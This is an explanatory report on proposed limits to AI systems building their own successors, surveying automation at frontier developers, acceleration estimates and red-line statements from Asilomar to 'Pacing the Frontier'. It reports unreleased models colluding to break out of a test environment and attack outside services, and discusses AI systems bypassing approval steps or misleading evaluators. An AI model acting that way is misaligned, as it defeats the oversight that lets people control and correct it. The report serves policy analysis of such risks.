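# Limits and red lines on fully automated training of successor AI systems

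## How AI systems take part in building their successors

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models. For most of the field's history, their staff did all the work of coming up with ideas, writing code, running the training and evaluating the results. Since 2025, the companies have given a growing share of this work to their existing models. Scientists, legislators and some developers now want a rule against AI systems doing all of it without human approval.

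A successor model is a new or substantially improved model that a developer builds with the help of an earlier one. It may or may not share the earlier model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. In automated AI research, AI systems design, code, run and judge the experiments and training runs that produce better AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the repeating process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. In full RSI, a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

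Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and add, "We are not there yet". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, applies it to any process in which AI systems use their own improvements to build more capable versions. A ban based on the Reuters definition could cover what Anthropic's engineers do every day, while a ban on the fully autonomous form would, by the developers' own account, not yet apply to anything.

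### The stages of making a frontier model

The work begins with deciding which ideas deserve an experiment, such as a network design that might give a better model for the same computation. People still make most of these decisions. Anthropic claims that Claude, its family of models, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but concedes that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal. To test the models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64%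 of the time. The models did much worse in a check on 127 moments where the researcher's move had been a strong one, winning only about 20% of the time.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers set the tasks and review the results, but Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for defects before they can merge, including code that another Claude model wrote. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

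Developers next prepare the data. They collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide on the mixture. Language models can score documents for quality and write artificial examples where there isn't enough human writing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives no figures for this stage. As far as is publicly known, staff still choose what data to include.

Pretraining is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across that whole body of data. People decide when to start it and how much computing power to spend. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, The Straits Times reported. AI helps to keep training running and to make it faster. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training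 jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the one debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

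A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful through examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards outputs that score well. People decide what counts as good behaviour, though AI models can do much of the scoring. Models may become more capable than the people or systems that supervise them, so Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring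 rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Staff then evaluate the model's abilities and dangers. AI does some of this grading too. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, based on a Claude judge's grading of the sessions. People choose the tests and decide which results should worry them. Sometimes they bring in outside groups, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models.

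The remaining step is deciding to use the model. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, estimate that AI companies use their best models in-house for weeks to months before release. Anthropic had at least three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The decision to use a model internally matters more for building successors than the decision to release it, because the model can start helping with the next one as soon as research staff have it. People make that decision, and Anthropic recently added a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve future ones.

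### How far the automation has gone

It is hard to infer productivity from the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and his conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

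Staff members' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in that report gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's general difficulty in judging their own speed. Tom's Hardware says that nobody has audited the figures in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

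Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic's own models do the rating, and its September 2026 count shows the share rising from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Its next target is a true automated researcher by March 2028, a date that Fist and Khan attribute to its chief executive,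 Sam Altman.

All of these accounts come from the developers themselves. The nearest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

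Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may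 have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest of these. Another said AI lets people try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to code.

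Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. A public benchmark analysis gives some support for the doubling, but it would also fit a much smaller figure.

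Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if capability growth has really doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that make each unit of compute more effective, so the growth rates of the two add. If compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must supply all of the extra growth. If they had supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now grow three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three. Finding new multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so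 a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings her estimate to about ten times.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own work had sped up about twelvefold. The two figures are surprisingly consistent, and they show at least that a twelvefold gain for individual staff is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. However, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

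None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement, which the developers say is not happening. Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though they might be able to "in the near future". METR's findings are consistent with this. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers did describe "signs of life".

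### Why people want limits

The most immediate worry is that progress will outrun testing. It takes time to find out what a model can do, and more time to build defences against it. Fist and Khan suggest that, if automated research speeds up progress enough, jumps as large as the one in hacking skill that came with Claude Mythos might arrive every week or every day. They are most concerned about biology, where a model might help someone engineer a virus before anyone has protective equipment or safeguards ready. METR has already told Anthropic that Mythos Preview, which could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. It is uncertain whether progress will get that fast. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Shortages of chips or electricity could impose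 such a limit. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months but was not confident that it had understood the bottlenecks. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. thezvi replies that the acceleration becomes clear only once the data include unreleased models. That may be right, but outsiders cannot test those models.

People may also stop understanding what they are building, even if progress does not speed up. As AI does more of the work, people are left to review it, and their review is of little use unless they can follow the work. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of its staff believe that it roughly is. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. This is a single anecdote, but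 the backlog in code review also suggests that people are struggling to keep up with the work. Fist and Khan treat reduced oversight as a route to harm separate from speed, and refer readers to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for a taxonomy of such risks. They also cite CSET on how AI has taken over more research tasks from people with each recent model release.

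Finally, a fault in one model might pass to the next. A model that writes training code, produces examples or scores answers can shape its successor in many ways, by accident or by design. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that departs from what their developers intended) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Fist and Khan worry about a more deliberate kind of fault. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment and attack outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. If models with similar tendencies were in charge of training new ones, they could undermine the safeguards meant for them. Anthropic also thinks models might be aligned well enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop. There is less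 evidence for inherited faults than for the other worries. The July incident involved collusion among models running at the same time, and neither Anthropic nor Fist and Khan describe a case in which a model passed a fault on to its successor.

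## How scientists' statements have worded the limit, 2017 to 2026

Scientists began asking for limits on self-improving AI well before any model could do useful work on its successor, and they have since repeated the request in several joint statements. None of these statements is binding, but their wording matters because later proposals borrow from it, and a change of two or three words can determine how much a rule would forbid.

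### Asilomar and Oxford

The oldest of these clauses is Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference that year. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Under Principle 22, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

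Principle 22 permits recursive self-improvement. A developer may build such a system as long as someone takes strict precautions, but the principle doesn't specify who must take them or how strict they must be. It also doesn't require anyone to agree beforehand. Under principle 16, people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, but nothing links this to principle 22.

The word "designed" narrows the clause further. In 2017 it was natural to picture a program written to rewrite itself. Claude is a general-purpose model that Anthropic also uses to build the next Claude, so a developer could argue that principle 22 doesn't apply to it. The institute's counter shows 5,720 signatures, although a breakdown on the same page, presumably older, gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others.

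In October 2023 a much smaller group met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened it with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) published the group's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement has no clause on self-improvement. It recommends "defining clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, but does not define those lines.

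The 19 signatories put the burden on developers to satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they wanted that proof during training as well as before deployment. A rule that applied only at release would miss any successor model that a company keeps in-house.

### The Beijing clause

The scientists supplied the missing list at their second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, the first titled "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Under it, no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval ...". A second sentence extends this beyond exact copies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

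Asilomar had required precautions, while the Beijing statement required a human decision. A developer with excellent safeguards who let a model improve itself without being asked to would satisfy principle 22 but cross the Beijing line. A developer who approved and helped with the same work but had poor safeguards would violate principle 22 without crossing the Beijing line.

"Assistance" is the strictest requirement in the sentence, and later versions tend to omit it. If a research director approves a training run that AI systems then design, code, carry out and judge by themselves, the run has human approval but, read literally, no human assistance. The Beijing text would therefore ban full recursive self-improvement even where people consent to it. But the signatories did not say how much help counts, and an engineer who only starts the job or allocates the chips is assisting in some sense.

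The phrase "should be able to" in the first red line is also puzzling. It concerns what a system can do, whereas the second red line, on power seeking, concerns actions, since a system should not "take actions" to unduly increase its influence. Approval normally applies to acts, so it is odd to make an ability depend on it. The first red line could mean that developers must confine every system so that it cannot go ahead unless people agree and help. A model with all the skills needed to build its successor could then comply, if the confinement held. The red line could instead mean that no system may have those skills.

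The organisers seem to have taken it in the second sense. Their announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), speaks of "prohibiting the development of AI systems that can autonomously replicate, improve" and do the other things listed, without mentioning approval. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* inserts the same paraphrase in brackets into a later IDAIS statement. The first reading would allow OpenAI to build the automated researcher it has set as its target for March 2028, provided that people kept control of what it was allowed to start, while the second would prohibit building it at all. The statement's own words fit the first reading better, since the phrase about approval would be unnecessary under the second.

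The second sentence closes a loophole by extending the rule to new systems. A model that trains a new network from scratch leaves its own weights unchanged, so strictly speaking it has neither copied nor improved itself. Yet the new network may be a more capable successor, which is the outcome that worries people. The rule still doesn't cover some harmless work, such as a large model training a small one that lacks similar ability.

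The signatories do not say which abilities count when comparing a new model with its predecessor. The new model may write better code but worse prose. For this topic, the obvious ability to compare is skill at AI research. A model that surpassed its predecessor only at AI research would look modest on a general test, but it would be the one most able to go on training successors.

The fifth red line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other lines. This supports the first red line, because people who approve an improvement rely partly on tests of the model, and their approval means little if the model can distort the results. As at Oxford, the signatories put the onus on developers, who might meet it through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". They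 wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets conditional on national rules meeting a common standard.

IDAIS lists 25 signatories to the Beijing statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, all Chinese AI companies. None works for an American frontier developer. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which falls short of adopting the red lines.

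### Venice, Shanghai and London

At its meeting in Venice in September 2024, the group mainly discussed how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the announcement *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The scientists did not rewrite the clause on self-improvement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers back to it and asks developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

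The scientists also proposed an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded it, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States "could require that independent experts approve" the safety case before any further training or deployment.

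The Beijing and Venice statements describe different kinds of approval. In the Beijing statement, an unspecified person approves what an AI system is about to do. In the Venice statement, outside experts approve a company's argument about its own model, whether people or machines will carry out the next stage of training. The Venice version is easier to turn into law because it specifies who decides and on what evidence. Its wording is also weaker, because "could require" is a suggestion to governments, while Beijing's "no AI system should" is a flat prohibition.

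At the July 2025 Shanghai meeting, which was about deception, the signatories declared that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS's summary, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Self-improvement does not appear in the summary, but the limit is again on actions, which outsiders may find easier to check than abilities.

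The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only at the end, as one of the broader challenges for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning. The scientists may have chosen these priorities because they expected groups with minimal technical skill to have some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. Earlier dialogues had produced the most demanding clause on self-improvement, but the London meeting focused on other risks just as developers were handing over more of their research to models.

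### The Global Call and the Athens workshop

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. In four short paragraphs, the signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The dangers they name include pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment, but not self-improvement or self-replication.

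Those come up only among the examples on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. One example would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers attribute this to a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists, evidently the one from Beijing, but their wording differs in three ways. They dropped "assistance", so a person could authorise a fully automated training run and then leave it alone. They added "significantly", which allows small improvements. They also left out the sentence about creating new systems, which leaves unclear whether the rule covers a successor with new weights. These changes may be the result of hasty summarising, but a law based on the website's wording would be weaker than the statement the scientists signed.

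The example also fits poorly with the site's own definition of a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances", because it would allow self-improvement with authorisation. This makes it closer to a licensing rule than to a ban like the one proposed on the same page for AI control of nuclear launches.

The organisers state that the campaign is not about endorsing particular red lines, and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Yao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. They signed a request for red lines in general, so their signatures do not show that they all support a limit on self-improvement.

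Earlier that year, the World Economic Forum (2025) had listed "unauthorized self-replication" among its examples of boundaries that AI systems must not cross. It pointed to the Beijing statement for a similar idea, but its list left out improvement, the other half of the Beijing clause. Copying is easier to picture than improvement and probably easier to detect. But a rule against models copying themselves without permission does little to stop a model from building a better one.

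In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London, part of its annual Athens Roundtable, to work out what the red lines might be. Staff from governments, AI safety institutes and frontier companies took part, and remarks were not attributable. In *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society records the ideas that gathered notable support and warns that they do not represent full consensus.

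The participants worried that a "capability explosion" could come from companies using AI to automate their research, or from systems that update their own weights as they run. The red line they discussed covers only the second route, so it is too narrow for the danger they described. Under the heading of recursive self-improvement, it would ban "autonomous real-time updating of model weights" and online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. It would not affect Anthropic's way of working, because Claude helps write the code for a separate training run that produces a separate model. The ban is also too broad in one respect, because a literal reading might cover an ordinary recommendation system that learns from each day's clicks.

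AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that help is growing gradually, so participants thought any cut-off would look arbitrary and provoke technical and political dispute. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security and to present superficial human oversight as sufficient. They suggested, among other things, automatic restrictions that would take effect when a model's capabilities passed certain milestones, but the report describes those thresholds as "yet to be defined". Some participants hoped that the national AI safety institutes would define workable thresholds for self-improvement.

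### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute issued another statement in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general. In its single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 public figures and AI experts had signed by the day of the statement's release. The Future of Life Institute has since counted over 106,000 signatures.

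This wording prohibits superintelligence itself, however a developer reaches it. A company could break the prohibition without automating any of its research, or automate all of it and still comply, as long as the resulting system fell short of superintelligence. People who fear that self-improvement leads quickly to superintelligence may see little practical difference between this and a limit on automated research. The difference matters to an inspector, who can check how a company is training a model today but would have to predict whether the model will turn out superintelligent.

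Employees of the AI companies wrote the most recent text, "Pacing the Frontier", and published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack had shaken even Altman, who said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

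In the open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, frontier lab employees see a real risk that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

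The letter forbids nothing, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories want the means to slow down, but they don't say when anyone should use them or who would decide. That restraint probably helped to attract signatures. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

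| Statement | What it would limit | Condition | Addressed to | Signatories | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principle 22 (2017) | A design: systems made to improve or copy themselves rapidly | Strict safety and control measures | Nobody named | 5,720 | Voluntary principle |
| CHAI, Oxford statement (2023) | Red lines still to be defined | Developers satisfy regulators | Governments, developers | 19 scientists and policy experts | Recommendation |
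| IDAIS, Beijing (2024) | An ability: copying or improving itself, or creating systems of similar or greater ability | Human approval and assistance | Mainly governments | 25, Chinese and Western | Recommendation |
| IDAIS, Venice (2024) | Further training or deployment above early-warning thresholds | Experts may have to approve a safety case | Mainly governments | 33, Chinese and Western | Recommendation |
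| IDAIS, Shanghai (2025) | Actions that AI must never take | International verification | Developers, governments | Chinese and Western scientists | Recommendation |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, main text (2025) | Unacceptable risks in general | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Governments | Over 300 figures, over 90 organisations | Public appeal |
| The same campaign's website | An ability: copying or significantly improving itself | Human authorisation | Governments | None for this example | Illustration |
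| The Future Society, Athens workshop (2025) | An act: a system updating its own weights in real time | None; an outright ban | Policymakers | None; 76 took part | Ideas without full consensus |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | A result: superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Over 106,000 | Public appeal |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | Nothing yet; asks for tools to slow automated AI development | None stated | US government | Over 1,200 employees | Petition |

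### How much agreement there is

Many people signed more than one of these statements, so adding the lists together would count them more than once. Of the 25 people who signed in Beijing, 18 signed again in Venice, and at least ten also signed the Global Call. The signatures cannot show what AI researchers in general think, because the IDAIS meetings bring together people who already take the danger seriously and the public letters collect signatures from whoever agrees. A survey would measure general opinion better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Members of that community have since appeared at international forums and signed international statements, but their prominence abroad may not reflect opinion among their colleagues in China.

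Leading scientists from both countries and executives of Chinese AI companies signed the Beijing text, which includes a specific and demanding sentence about self-improvement. This is good evidence that at least some Chinese experts would consider such a limit. The signatures do not commit the Chinese government or any other, and no state has signed any of these statements.

There is less agreement among the people who would have to obey a limit. Pachocki and Amodei both signed "Pacing the Frontier", which restricts nothing. Pachocki also signed the Global Call, whose main text does not mention self-improvement. Neither is on the list of Beijing signatories, and Sam Bowman, the one Anthropic researcher who signed in Venice, endorsed the Beijing red lines only by reference. Bengio signed in both cities and went further in September 2026, when he called for a ban.

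## What exactly a limit would forbid

A rule against fully automated training could forbid a capability, an act or a process. A capability rule would forbid AI systems that are able to improve themselves or build their equals. An act rule would forbid a system from doing either without a person's approval. A process rule would forbid any development loop that produces a better model without people taking part. A small change in wording can easily turn one kind of rule into another. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) at one point quotes the Beijing clause as "No AI system should copy or improve itself", which omits the original's "be able to" and so turns a limit on a capability into a limit on an act.

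Under a capability rule, a developer would have to test each model for the forbidden ability during and after training, and stop work on any model that showed it. Having such a model would break the rule even if nobody used it. But skill at AI research isn't a separate skill that a developer can leave out. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research). A strict capability rule would therefore come close to a limit on coding models.

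A model's ability also depends on its harness, the set of prompts, tools and policies it works with. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) follows a small, 4-billion-parameter model through 13 rounds of edits to its harness. In the first three rounds, its score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.225 without any change to its weights. A developer could test a model, find it below the line, and push it over a month later by giving it better tools.

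Under an act rule, no agent could start a training run or put a new model to work until an authorised person had agreed, and the developer would keep a record of who agreed to what. A system could break the rule by bypassing the approval step, much as OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026. Staff could also undermine it by giving their agents standing permission. The main difficulty is deciding how much one approval covers, which could be a single training run, a month of experiments or a whole research programme. A rule that doesn't specify this leaves the choice to the developer.

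A process rule covers the whole loop of AI research and development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a property of this whole system, in which a gain in capability raises research productivity after a delay. Under a process rule, a developer would have to keep people at stated points in the system, such as choosing the experiments or reading the results, and show that they were there. Removing them would breach the rule even if everyone had agreed to it. The Beijing statement's demand for human "assistance" as well as approval is a rudimentary process rule.

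### Hard cases

For years, developers have used programs to search for better model designs. In the classical version, the program varies settings such as the learning rate within a pipeline that people have fixed. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University called ASI-Evolve does more, running a continuous loop that creates variations of AI models, alters how they train and adjusts the data they learn from.

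In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. One PhD student in the interview study expected companies to keep their largest base models private and distil them into the cheaper models that customers use. One AI system helps to make another in this case, but the new one is usually weaker and staff run the procedure. Training on AI-written data or AI feedback is similar, except that the new model may well be stronger than the one that helped. A model may score many answers within one run that a person approved, and its errors can go unnoticed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

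People at Anthropic now routinely merge training code written by AI. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers there must check such code line by line because the model too often produces code that doesn't work. The human step therefore catches errors, at least for now.

The hardest case for any wording of a limit is A-Evolve-Training, a system that Amazon researchers built to do post-training without people. Shi, He and colleagues (*A-Evolve-Training*, 2026) entered it in a public competition to improve a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model at logic puzzles. People first prepared and checked a workspace containing the base model, the data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation. Nobody then intervened until the final submission several weeks later.

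The campaign had four rounds. In each, eight identical agents started from a fresh copy of the workspace. One reran the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the training recipe and the data, launched the jobs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent summarised the round, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search policy for the next one. The system's score on the competition leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

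Shi and colleagues put more weight on how the search changed during the campaign. In the third round the agents raised the internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores, and the fourth round ended with a lower internal score, 0.89, and the best leaderboard score of the campaign. Shi and colleagues conclude that an automated loop can revise the rules of its own search. That seems a little generous, because the meta agent could not change its own instructions, which already included treating the leaderboard as authoritative and watching the gap between the two scores. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated, as they acknowledge. They have since run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without human entries for comparison this shows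 only that the loop runs at that size.

A-Evolve-Training is an awkward case for a lawmaker because it ran for weeks without people but stayed within limits that people had set. It was also not recursive, since every round went back to the same workspace and the improved Nemotron model never took over any of the agents' work.

Some agents improve without any new training. The small model in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* improved through edits to its prompts and tools alone. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning from its tasks by refining its own instructions, skills and memory. It got better at tasks it had not practised, without any change to its weights. Work to extend the method to weights is ongoing, and the developers of MiniMax 2.7, a Chinese model, have made some progress towards that kind of learning. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI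 to improve* reports their claim that the model could update its memory and build skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning.

The table applies the three rules to these cases, taking each rule in its plain wording.

| Case | Capability rule | Act rule | Process rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search over model designs | Forbids it if the search can produce the searching system's equal | Permits it if one approval covers every design | Forbids it if nobody takes part between designs |
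| Distillation into a smaller model | Permits it, since staff run the procedure | Permits it with approval | Permits it |
| Training on AI-written data or AI feedback | Permits it | Permits it once a person approves the run | Permits it, unless people must do the scoring |
| Training code that an agent writes and a person merges | Forbids the model if it could manage without the person | Permits it | Permits it, however little the person reads |
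| A-Evolve-Training | Unclear: the agents improved another model and did not build their own equal | Permits it if one approval covers all four rounds | Forbids it |
| An agent that rewrites its own tools | Forbids it, unless "itself" means only the weights | Forbids it unless a person approves the edits | Forbids it if nobody takes part |
| A model that keeps learning in use | Forbids it | Permits it if approval at release covers later learning | Forbids it |

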